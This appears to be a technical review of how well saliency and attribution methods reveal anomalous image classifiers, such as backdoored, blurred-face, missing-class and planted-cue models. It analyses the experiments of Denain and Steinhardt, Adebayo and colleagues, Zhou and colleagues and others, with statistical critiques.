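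The stylized model's low accuracy would have been enough to identify it without the maps. A more informative test would use a network like the one Geirhos and colleagues gave a final round of training on ordinary images, which restored its accuracy. None of the 24 models was trained this way, so the experiment can't show whether the maps reveal earlier stylized training when accuracy doesn't.

None of the methods detected the blurred-face model or the three missing-class models. All five methods were tested on the same blurred-face model, and a method that detects half of all such models would have a 50% chance of missing it. The misses on the missing-class models are stronger evidence, but a method that detects half of all missing-class models would still miss three in a row one time in eight.

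The other distance measures led to four detections. With VGG, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM each detected one of the three missing-class models. With SqueezeNet, Guided Backpropagation detected one missing-class model, and caricatures from one late layer detected the blurred-face model, although the average over all seven layers did not. Counting each caricature layer separately, the researchers made 144 comparisons for these four models across the three distance measures. At a false alarm rate of one in thirteen, the same number of comparisons with normal models would have led to about eleven detections. The comparisons are far from independent, but four detections are no sign that the methods can find such models.

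The results for backdoors and printed numbers differed greatly between methods. Caricatures detected all six backdoored models but only one of the four models trained with printed numbers, while Integrated Gradients detected one backdoored model and all four printed-number models. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect therefore can't tell which method to choose. She could run all five and treat a model as suspicious if any of them flags it. This would have caught ten of the fourteen models that the researchers class as subtle, all except the blurred-face and missing-class models. But if the five methods made their errors independently, it would also flag a third of normal models.

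The shift in one of these fourteen models was not really subtle, because printing the number on every training image greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. The paper doesn't list which printed-number models each method detected, but this one was probably the easiest to detect. If so, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and Caricatures detected none of the three whose accuracy fell less.

Integrated Gradients detected all four under all three distance measures, which is unlikely to be chance. The test images had no printed numbers, so the method must have responded to a difference in how the models process ordinary pictures. One possible reason is that a network that has learned to use the corner remains sensitive to it even when it contains only background. This is the experiment's best evidence that a saliency map can reveal a subtle anomaly when the cue is absent.

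Denain and Steinhardt describe their results as robust to the choice of distance measure, which is true of the general pattern but not of every number. For the same classifiers and maps, Guided Backpropagation detected four of the six backdoored models when the maps were compared using AlexNet, one using VGG and five using SqueezeNet.

Averaging over layers can make a small difference easier to detect. Caricatures from single layers detected between zero and five of the six backdoored models, but the average over the seven layers detected all six. The random differences between normal models may partly cancel out in the average, while a difference due to the backdoor remains. Detection was probably also easier because half of the backdoored models had the trigger on 30 to 50 percent of their training images, far more than a cautious attacker would use.

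### Which images the methods picked out

For the localization test, Denain and Steinhardt gave each method 40 normal images and 40 on which the abnormal model should behave differently, and checked whether the affected images had higher anomaly scores. For a backdoor or a printed number, they added the trigger or number to test images. For a missing class, they used pictures of that class. For blurred faces, they used harmonica pictures that contain faces, because blurring lowers accuracy most on harmonicas. They left out noise, stylized images and adversarial training, which change a model's behaviour on almost every image.

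The results need a margin for chance. The researchers give a 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 0.6 for the AUROC of a method that cannot tell the two groups apart. This is too narrow. With $m$ images in each group and no ties, the standard deviation of a chance AUROC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2m+1}{12m^2}}=\sqrt{\frac{81}{19{,}200}}\approx 0.065$$

for $m=40$. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.127, so the interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.63. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 covers only about 88 percent of chance results, and the researchers would have needed about 65 images in each group to justify it. The correction doesn't affect their main findings, but it makes a few weak results, such as an AUROC of 0.61, indistinguishable from chance.

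| Affected images | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures (range over layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor trigger (six models) | 1.00 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.37–0.93 |
| Number, printed on 10% of training images | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.42–0.57 |
| Number, on 30% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.43–0.55 |
| Number, on 50% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.40–0.57 |
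| Number, on 100% | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.39–0.77 |
| Harmonica pictures with faces | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.28–0.82 |
| Missing class: Welsh springer spaniel | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.38–0.66 |
| Missing class: academic gown | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.32–0.61 |
| Missing class: backpack | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.41–0.67 |

In the paper, 54 percent of all AUROC values lie between 0.4 and 0.6. This figure understates how well the saliency maps performed, because most of the values come from the seven caricature layers. About two thirds of the caricature results fall in that range, compared with about a quarter of the results for the four attribution methods.

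All four attribution methods picked out the images with backdoor triggers almost perfectly. But a trigger changes the model's prediction on nearly every image, so an auditor who had such images could see the problem from the predictions alone. The changed predictions may also account for part of the difference in the maps, since each map explains the class that its own model predicts. This explanation doesn't apply to Guided Backpropagation, which reached an AUROC of 1.00 even though its maps hardly depend on the class.

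When a number is printed on a picture, it presumably matches the picture's class, so the abnormal and normal models mostly make the same prediction, but for different reasons. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation identified most of these pictures when the number had appeared on at most half of the training images. Grad-CAM performed no better than chance, perhaps because its 7 by 7 map in a ResNet-50 is too coarse to show a small number in the corner.

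Denain and Steinhardt were surprised that localization tended to get worse when every training image had a number. With Integrated Gradients, the AUROC fell to 0.42. A likely reason is that the model trained on these images is abnormal on ordinary pictures as well. Localization depends on a contrast between two groups of images, which disappears if the maps are unusual for both. Denain and Steinhardt excluded the adversarially trained models from the test for a similar reason.

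The methods mostly failed to detect missing classes, even though all 40 affected images showed the missing class and the model misclassified every one. For academic gowns and backpacks, no attribution result fell outside the corrected chance interval, which fits the expectation that removing a class hardly changes the features. The exception was the spaniel, supposedly the hardest case, where Grad-CAM reached 0.81 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.74.

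All four attribution methods picked out the harmonica pictures, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.87, or from 0.76 to 0.90 with SqueezeNet as the distance measure. Even the lowest value is four standard deviations above chance.

Changed predictions are unlikely to be the main reason for these results. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, blurring lowered accuracy on harmonicas by about nine percentage points, so the model probably still predicts the same class for most of these pictures. Suppose its prediction changed on 30% of them, that these always had higher scores than the normal pictures, and that the rest were indistinguishable from normal ones. The AUROC would then be $0.3\times 1+0.7\times 0.5=0.65$, well below the results. The maps therefore probably changed on many pictures that the model still classifies as before, which is what an auditor would hope for.

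However, the blurred faces may not be the cause. Two normal models with different seeds may also process harmonica pictures differently, and such a difference would affect all 40 pictures at once. The chance interval doesn't allow for this, because it treats the pictures as independent. The caricatures give some reason for concern. At one layer, the harmonica pictures scored clearly lower than the normal ones (AUROC 0.28), which the researchers could not explain. At another layer, academic gowns reached only 0.32. Neither blurring nor removing a class should make a model's maps look unusually normal.

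A simple control would be to treat each of the twelve reference models as the suspect in turn, compare it with the other eleven and compute the AUROC on the same harmonica pictures. If none of the twelve came close to 0.85, blurring would be the likely cause. The paper reports no such control, but the published models and images are enough to run it.

### Why a difference on a few images disappears in the average

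The blurred-face model passed as normal in the detection test, although its maps for harmonica pictures were unusual. Both results can hold because the test averages over random images, very few of which show harmonicas.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose the model has an average anomaly score of 1.5 on harmonica pictures and 1.0 on all others, and that scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.35. The probability that a random harmonica picture scores higher than another random picture is

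$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.5-1.0}{0.35\sqrt 2}\right)\approx 0.84$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This AUROC is close to the ones that Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients achieved.

Now consider the detection test. An average over 50 images has a standard deviation of $0.35/\sqrt{50}\approx 0.05$. If the reference models vary around 1 by this amount, the highest of the twelve will typically have an average of about 1.08. One ImageNet class in a thousand is "harmonica", so there is only a 5 percent chance that a random sample of 50 contains even one harmonica picture. If it does contain one, the suspect's expected average is

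$$\frac{49\times 1.0+1.5}{50}=1.01$$

This is far below 1.08. The sample would need at least nine harmonica pictures to raise the expected average above that of the highest reference model, which almost never happens by chance.

Blurring may also have a small effect on other pictures with faces. About 17 percent of ImageNet images contain a face, so a sample of 50 would include about eight or nine. If the score on all of these were 1.1, the overall average would rise to only about 1.02.

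A larger random sample would not solve the problem. In the example, harmonica pictures raise the model's average over all of ImageNet by 0.0005. To distinguish such a small difference from random variation, the auditor would need more than a million images, twenty-odd times as many as the usual test set contains.

To find the shift in the maps, the auditor has to know which pictures to check. If she already suspects harmonicas, she can use 50 pictures of them instead. The suspect model's average would then be about 1.5, which would be easy to detect as long as the reference models vary no more on harmonica pictures than on others.

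She could look for the right images by scoring every picture in the test set and inspecting those with the highest scores. The usual ImageNet test set has 50,000 pictures, 50 of which show harmonicas. In the example, 25 of these would score above 1.5, but so would about 7.6 percent of the others, or roughly 3,800 pictures. Fewer than one in a hundred of the pictures above that threshold would show a harmonica. An AUROC of 0.84 is therefore much less useful when one image in a thousand is affected than when half are, as in the experiment.

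Averaging the scores by class would work better. The average for "harmonica" would be about 1.5, while other classes would typically be within 0.1 of 1. The auditor couldn't apply the original detection rule to each class, because its false alarm rate of one in thirteen would flag about 77 of a normal model's 1,000 classes. She would have to look for unusually large deviations, and how well this works depends on how often normal models have quirks on single classes. Denain and Steinhardt did not attempt such a search. The search would fail if the affected pictures were spread over many classes.

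Backdoors show a more extreme form of the same problem. Integrated Gradients detected only one of the six backdoored models from ordinary images, but it picked out images with the trigger almost perfectly. An ordinary test set contains no triggers, so sorting its images by class or score would not reveal any. The auditor can detect the backdoor from such a set only if it has also changed how the model processes ordinary images, as it apparently did in the models that Caricatures detected.

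Dilution can't fully explain the results for missing classes. A random sample of 50 images will usually contain no backpack, but the maps also didn't stand out when the researchers tested only images of backpacks. An auditor who already suspected the right class would learn little from these maps, but she would notice at once that the model never predicts "backpack".

### How easy the test is, and what it requires

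Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made the test easy. They argue that failing it is strong evidence that a method is not sensitive enough, while passing it proves little. They consider it easy mainly because the reference models are so similar, and they cite earlier work in which ImageNet accuracy varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. In practice, models also differ in architecture and training settings, so their maps would vary more and an abnormal model would be harder to distinguish. Localization was also easier than in practice, because the researchers supplied the affected images.

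The argument is convincing for localization but less so for detection. If a method cannot tell backpacks from other pictures in a model that has never seen a backpack, it is unlikely to do better in a realistic search. For detection, the reference models made the test easy, but the random images made it very hard to detect a change that affects only one class, because even a perfect map would look normal on pictures that the model processes normally. The failure to detect the blurred-face model therefore reflects the choice of images as well as the methods. A sample with more faces and more objects held near the mouth would have been a fairer test.

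The approach also requires reference models, which is a serious limitation. Many laboratories can afford to train twelve ResNet-50s on ImageNet, but they need the unaltered training data to do so. An auditor who can see both those data and the developer's can compare the two datasets directly. An auditor who has only the unaltered data could check the delivered model against the reference models, or could simply use a reference model instead. Comparing maps is most useful when the auditor has to judge the delivered model and cannot inspect its training data.

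A large new model may have no normal versions to compare it with. Denain and Steinhardt acknowledge this, and add that a new model may differ from older ones in many ways that don't matter. They suggest defining abnormal behaviour as a departure from a specification instead. The auditor would then have to state in advance what the model should do. For example, she could specify that its prediction must not depend on a mark in the corner, but only if she had thought of such a mark.

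In some cases, later work does without reference models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a small set of trusted samples instead. Its method uses influence functions, a technique from training-data attribution, to estimate how closely the model's output on a new input is connected to its behaviour on the trusted samples. If the trusted samples cannot account for the output, the method treats it as abnormal. On BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoor tests, it achieved an average defence rating of 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. But it judges individual inputs, so it can detect a problem only when it receives an input that triggers the abnormal behaviour. The result also covers only backdoors, which saliency maps localized well in the 2022 experiment, and not blurred faces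 or missing classes.

Denain and Steinhardt suggested repeating their experiment with other architectures, but nobody seems to have published a repetition. The results may well depend on the use of a ResNet-50. The position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that, with both methods it compared, a ResNet's maps for X-ray images were unstable between two stages of training. If the maps of normally trained models agree more closely in another architecture, a smaller change in the data would make a suspect model stand out.

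## Tests with planted cues whose place in the image is known

Comparing a suspect model's map with those of normal models can show that the map is unusual, but not whether it correctly identifies what the model uses. To test that, researchers need to know which part of the image the model uses. They alter the training images so that one region predicts the label, confirm that the trained model uses the region, and measure how much importance the map gives it. A method that misses the planted cue is also unlikely to detect cues that enter the training data by accident.

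The hardest part is confirming that the model uses the region containing the planted cue, because the model may also rely on the object. Three studies from 2020 to 2022 handled this problem in different ways, which is one reason their conclusions differ.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. In all 8,600 training photographs, they had placed the birds against the sky and the dogs in a bamboo forest. The network correctly classified 97 percent of test pictures that contained only sky or bamboo, so it had learned the backgrounds.

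The researchers compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two answer keys. One key assigns all importance to the background and none to the animal. Thirteen methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70 with this key, while VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad stayed below 0.08. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image instead of their average. The other key multiplies the first by the map of the background without the animal. With this key, all the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad scored highest.

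VarGrad's jump from 0.075 to 0.98 suggests that the scores depend heavily on how dark the maps are. If two images are both completely black, all means and variances in the SSIM formula are zero, and the score is $k_1k_2/(k_1k_2)=1$. Squaring or taking variances tends to produce a nearly black map with a few bright pixels. Such a map scores very low against a uniformly bright background but high against a key made from another such map, even if the bright pixels are in different places.

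Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, raise a more basic objection. They trained a model on the same data, and it did well on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together. The 97 percent shows that the background was enough for the network, but the network may still have used the animal. A map that gives the animal some importance may therefore be more accurate than the key. They also point out that a background with a dog-shaped hole in it still reveals a dog.

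The objection is sound, so the scores cannot measure how accurate the maps are. But the network did use the background, and the maps did highlight it. The study is still evidence that attribution methods can show a large visible cue to somebody who knows what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues had less success with mislabelled pictures. They swapped the labels of 10 percent of the training set and compared the maps for those pictures with maps of the same pictures from a model trained on the correct labels. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps hardly reflected the wrong labels. This is perhaps unsurprising with only two classes, because evidence for "bird" is also evidence against "dog", and a map of absolute values looks the same in both cases. The network may also have failed to learn many of the wrong labels, since it could have reached its training accuracy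 of about 93 percent by learning only a third of them.

The study also covered two faults that do not come from the training data. In one test, the researchers replaced the weights of a trained VGG-16 network with random values, layer by layer from the top. Guided Backpropagation and five related methods produced almost the same maps even after the upper layers had been randomized. In the other test, the researchers compared maps of clothing images from a model trained on clothing with maps from models trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. The gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.57 to 0.70, although the models' rankings of the pixels by importance were unrelated. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.80 or more in all three comparisons. Maps can therefore look alike even when the models have learned different tasks.

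### Making the alteration the only useful clue

Zhou and colleagues wanted a dataset on which a model could not succeed without the planted cue. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, and randomly switched some of the labels, so that each picture kept its original label with probability $r$. With $r=0.5$, the bird no longer predicts the label. They then altered only the pictures whose new label was positive. A model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, in this case 50 percent, so a model that scores above 95 percent must be using it.

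The tests used five alterations: a watermark with the letters "IMG" and four digits, a blur outside a central circle, a gradual darkening towards the centre, a vertical stripe with shifted hues, and a vertical stripe in which random colours replaced some of the pixels. Each alteration affects only part of the picture, so even the blur and the hue shift have a known place.

The measure is the share of a map's total importance that falls inside the altered region $R$:

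$$\text{Attr\%}(R)=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$ and $D$ is the number of pixels. The region $R$ includes every place where the alteration could occur. For example, the watermark appears at a random position within a rectangle, and $R$ is the whole rectangle because a model can also use the absence of a watermark there to predict the negative label. A correct map should score close to 100 percent, while a random map's score is about equal to the region's share of the image.

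Of the 100 ResNet-34 networks that the researchers trained, 70 exceeded 95 percent accuracy. They computed gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP maps for these, and none of the methods consistently came close to 100 percent. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 percent where the region covered 40 percent of the image. The average pixel inside the region thus received

$$\frac{0.69/0.40}{0.31/0.60}\approx 3.3$$

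times as much importance as the average pixel outside it. But almost a third of the importance fell on pixels that could not have helped the model.

This measure understates how clearly a viewer would see a small mark on the map. Suppose the region covers 1 percent of the image, each pixel in it has an importance of 1, and every other pixel has 0.01. The mark would be obvious, yet its share of the total importance is only $0.01/(0.01+0.0099)$, or about 50 percent. A low share is more serious for a large region, such as a blurred surround, because the region has no bright spot that would stand out from the importance scattered elsewhere.

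The results depended strongly on the alteration. Zhou and colleagues trained groups of five models with the same alteration in the same place at different strengths. For example, the watermark's font size ranged from 7 to 15 pixels and the width of the blur from 2 to 10. SHAP maps of watermarks consistently gave the altered region more importance as the watermark became easier to see. No other combination of method and alteration showed a consistent trend. The researchers note that people need these methods most for alterations that are hard to see.

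They also tracked how the maps changed during training. As a model's accuracy rises above 50 percent on this dataset, its reliance on the alteration must rise too, so the altered region's share of the importance should grow. That share grew steadily for SHAP with watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for the rest. An auditor comparing two versions of a model would therefore learn little from most of these maps about which version relied more on the cue.

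The methods also tended to show the presence of a watermark better than its absence. For a picture with a negative label, the correct map would highlight the rectangle where the watermark could have been. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the network outputs the negative class by default unless it detects the watermark. LIME has the added difficulty that it can easily hide a watermark but can hardly create a missing one.

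In a last set of 120 models, the researchers raised $r$ from 0.5 to 1, so that the bird gradually became informative again. They used the Shapley value to work out how much of the importance the alteration should still receive. If $a(M)$ is the accuracy possible with only the altered region, $a(O)$ the accuracy with only the rest of the image and $p$ the accuracy with both, the alteration's share is

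$$\frac{\big[a(M)-0.5\big]+\big[p-a(O)\big]}{2p-1}$$

On this dataset, $a(M)=p$ and $a(O)\le r$. For a nearly perfect classifier, the share is therefore at least $1.5-r$, which is 100 percent at $r=0.5$, 70 percent at $r=0.8$ and 50 percent at $r=1$. SHAP maps of watermarks followed this pattern, with a clear decline as $r$ rose. Gradient maps of watermarks stayed in the permitted range only for images with the watermark, and the other alterations showed no such pattern.

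The results for high $r$ deserve less weight because the calculation assigns importance to the watermark based on the information it contains, whether or not the model uses it. At $r=1$, the calculation would assign the watermark half of the importance even if the model ignored it and recognized the birds perfectly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their definition has counterintuitive consequences. The tests at $r=0.5$ don't have this problem and are the best evidence in the study.

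### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Removing all information about the object makes the correct answer clear but the task artificial. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) kept the original labels and tested whether each model had come to depend on a planted cue. The models sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. In each dataset, they added a cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

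To measure dependence, they took images without the cue that the model assigned to some other class, added the cue and counted how many moved to the class it belonged to. For a cue $c$ that belongs to class $j$, the spurious score is

$$SC = P\big(\text{prediction for } x+c \text{ is } j \;\big|\; \text{prediction for } x \text{ is not } j\big)$$

If adding the tag changes the model's prediction to pre-puberty for 90 of 100 hand X-rays, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. A high score shows that the cue can override the rest of the image, but not that the model ignores the rest. The study's answer key still gives the cue all the importance.

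Adebayo and colleagues then used SSIM for three comparisons. The known-cue measure compares a spurious model's map of an image containing the cue with the answer key. The cause-for-concern measure compares a spurious model's and a normal model's maps of an image without the cue, which is what an auditor who didn't know about the cue would see. The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of an image with the cue. A variant compares the normal model's map of that image with the answer key. The table shows the results for the hand X-rays.

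| Comparison | Cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known cue | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
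| Normal model against the key | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Known-cue scores were much higher for the tag than for the blur in all three datasets. The lowest score for the tag was 0.47, and the highest for the blur was 0.35. Results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can show a visible cue in an image that contains it but have difficulty showing a non-visible one.

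That conclusion is probably right, but the scores exaggerate the difference. The key for a tag is black almost everywhere, so a dark map matches most of it whatever the map shows at the tag. The key for a blurred background has a large bright area and is harder to match. A separate table in the appendix lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur on hand X-rays, under a label that the paper doesn't define. The values under the same label for the tag are close to the known-cue scores, which suggests that the label refers to the same comparison. If so, the two tables contradict each other on the blur, and the paper doesn't explain why. Zhou and colleagues' results are independent of both tables and also show the methods doing better with watermarks, at least for SHAP.

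The normal models' scores are a better guide to what the maps reveal. On hand X-rays, the gradient map matched the key with a score of 0.65 when the model relied on the tag and 0.56 when it didn't. On dog photographs, it scored slightly higher for the normal model, 0.76 against 0.71. The other three methods scored higher for spurious models on the dog photographs, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. Adebayo and colleagues take this to mean that the maps highlight tags the model doesn't use, though the dark key may also explain part of the result. Either way, a close match with the key is weak evidence that a model relies on the tag.

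Guided Backpropagation had the highest known-cue scores for the tag in all three datasets and also the highest false-alarm scores. It would have ranked first in a comparison that included only spurious models.

### The missing comparison between two normal models

Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the methods cannot reveal an unknown cue, because the maps of spurious and normal models are too similar on images without it. Their figures don't support this as clearly as they suggest. By their rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The cause-for-concern scores for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients in all three datasets, so by that rule the maps were rather different. Only Guided Backpropagation, with scores of 0.64 to 0.75, produced maps as similar as they describe.

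A score of 0.37 between a spurious and a normal model is meaningful only relative to the score between two normal models. If two normal models also score 0.37, the tag has had no detectable effect on these maps, but if they score 0.60, the spurious model stands out clearly. Denain and Steinhardt's anomaly score includes the comparison between normal models in its denominator.

The 2022 study doesn't give the figure in its main text or appendix, though the researchers could have computed it. They trained five models with different random seeds for each condition, which makes ten pairs of normal models. Scores from the clothing pictures in their 2020 study can't serve as a substitute, because SSIM evidently depends too much on the kind of image. On those pictures, the gradient maps of unrelated models scored up to 0.70, almost twice as high as the maps of two models trained on nearly the same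 X-rays.

The published figures do allow a rough inference. A model trained with the tag should not resemble a normal model more closely than another normal model does. On hand X-rays with the gradient, the models trained with the tag scored about 0.37, so two normal models should score at least about that. The models trained with the blur scored only 0.28. With the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the blur scored 0.04 to 0.11 lower than the tag on all three datasets. Guided Backpropagation showed no consistent difference.

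If the researchers used the same normal models and images for both cues, training with the blur changed the maps of ordinary images more than changing the random seed does. Some of the differences are small compared with the reported standard errors of 0.01 to 0.05, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the effect is real, an auditor with reference models could detect a non-visible cue that she couldn't see in any single map. The effect would also be consistent with Denain and Steinhardt's result for Integrated Gradients on the printed-number models.

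### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two techniques that don't produce maps. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. The user collects images that show the concept, and a linear classifier learns to separate their activations in one layer from those of other images. The weights $v$ of this classifier point in the direction of the concept. The sensitivity of class $k$ is then

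$$S_k(x) = \nabla_h f_k\big(h(x)\big)\cdot v$$

where $h(x)$ is the layer's list of activations. It is positive if the logit rises when the activations move towards the concept.

For the hand X-rays, the TCAV concepts were six parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, plus the planted cues. When the researchers included the tag or the stripes, a statistical test found a difference between spurious and normal models, but it found none for the blur. When they compared only the six parts of the hand, the test couldn't distinguish the models for any cue. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the maps, but the auditor has to think of a cue before testing for it.

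A method called ACE proposes concepts automatically by dividing images into segments and grouping similar ones. In the researchers' test, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The other technique ranks training images with influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test image would change if a given training image were given slightly more weight. To make the calculation manageable, the researchers applied it to a linear model that imitated the network's outputs (correlation 0.87). When a test image had a planted cue, the spurious models' most influential training images more often contained the same cue. An auditor might notice that the top-ranked images all had a tag, but only if she had started with a tagged test image.

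A common quality check for such rankings would be misleading here. It counts how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the test image's own class, and a higher count is supposed to mean a better ranking. The count went up in models that had learned the spurious cue, presumably because the tagged training images all belong to one class.

The 2020 study's results had been more encouraging for both techniques. For 50 test images with a planted background, the researchers counted 91 percent of the 86 most influential training images as spurious. Every training image in the main experiment had a planted background, so they presumably counted those with the same background as the test image, which would be about half by chance. Influence functions also did better than maps at detecting wrong labels. When the researchers ranked the training images by each image's influence on its own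 loss, they had to check only 11 percent of the training set on average to find a mislabelled one. Both tests were small, and the researchers already knew the fault in each.

### Later tests with planted cues

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, applied the design to classifiers that diagnose an enlarged heart from chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 percent of the positive images, using the same share in the training and test sets. Classification scores rose with that share and became almost perfect at 100 percent, so the models did better on the usual test by using the cue.

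To make sure the cue mattered, the researchers evaluated the maps only on images where adding or removing it reversed the diagnosis. This answers Zhou and colleagues' objection separately for each image. They then measured what fraction of the cue's pixels ranked in the top 10 percent of the image's pixels by importance. A random map would score about 0.1. They also compared each image's maps with and without the cue, which should differ if the cue changes the prediction.

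SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal. Attri-Net is a classifier that first produces a map for each disease and then bases its decision on these maps alone. SHAP found the tags extremely well but had difficulty with the bright lines, probably because it assigns importance to whole segments of the image, and a thin line runs through many segments while a small tag fits inside one. In the examples shown, only Attri-Net made the lines recognizable to a person.

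The gradient-based methods, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, did poorly. Guided Backpropagation gave the cue about as much importance in models trained without it as in models trained on many images that contained it. That agrees with its false alarms in the 2022 study, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Sun and colleagues included only images where the cue reversed the prediction, even for the models trained without it. A map that highlighted the cue for those models was therefore not necessarily wrong.

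SHAP thus did best among the ordinary attribution methods in both studies that used a verified cue to compare it with the simpler gradient methods, though each study used a different version of SHAP. However, *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), which describes a model with a planted cue based on the 2020 experiment, ranks SG-IG-SQ, a squared and noise-averaged form of Integrated Gradients, as the most promising method for finding the cue. If that cue was also a background, the ranking is open to the same objection about the answer key. The choice of method matters a great deal in all these studies, but they differ on which method is best.

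All three cues in the chest X-ray study were visible, so the evidence on blur, hue and brightness still comes mainly from the 2021 and 2022 experiments.

Some later methods depend less on the auditor's choice of image. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a version of that classifier which also produces one summary picture per disease for the whole model. When the classifier was trained on X-rays in which the text "CXR-ROOM1" appeared only with an enlarged heart, the summary picture for that diagnosis clearly showed the text. The text was also faintly visible in the picture for edema, a build-up of fluid that often occurs with an enlarged heart. An auditor could have found the cue without suspecting it or selecting an image that contained it. This works only if the developers built the classifier this way from the start, so it doesn't help with a finished ResNet.

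Counterfactual methods generate a version of the image that the model would classify differently and use the difference between the two images as an attribution map. In an example from *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023), the X-ray of a patient with fluid around the lungs changed most around the medical devices. These devices were already common in the training images of sick patients, so this cue was not planted.

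Such cues are in one respect easier to find than the 2022 study suggests. Its cause-for-concern measure assumes that the auditor sees only images without the cue. But according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training set. An auditor who inspects maps from such a test set will come across the cue, and may well notice it if it is visible.

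## How much of a saliency map comes from the training

A saliency map depends on the picture, on the training data and on chance. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, write this as a formula. Training starts from random weights $\theta_0$ and uses the data $D$. If $T$ stands for the whole training procedure, including the random order in which it goes through the images, the map for an image $x$ is

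$$M = S\big(x,\, f_{T(\theta_0, D)}\big)$$

where $S$ is the attribution method. An auditor wants to learn something about $D$. If the image determines most of the map, a change in $D$ will hardly show. If chance has a large effect, two models trained on the same data will have different maps, and a difference between a suspect's map and a normal one proves little.

### Random weights and random labels

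*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether training affects a map at all. One, like the later test on VGG-16, replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer. If the map for an image of a bird looks the same afterwards, it cannot have shown what the network had learned about birds. The researchers ran this test on an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and on smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing.

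Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed nearly the same. For example, one network was trained to estimate a child's age from bone X-rays. Its Guided Backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable from those of a network with completely random weights.

In the Integrated Gradients map, the bird remained recognizable after several blocks of layers had received random weights, and the pixels kept a similar ranking by absolute attribution. When the signs were included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Training had therefore determined which pixels counted for the class and which against it, but a map of absolute values doesn't show this.

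The other test shuffles the training labels, which is in effect an extreme shift in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images of digits and clothing with shuffled labels. The networks reached more than 95 percent accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on test images. Their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed but still highlighted most of the digit, and Integrated Gradients maps still showed its shape. Someone who saw only a map of either of these last two kinds could easily think it came from a working classifier.

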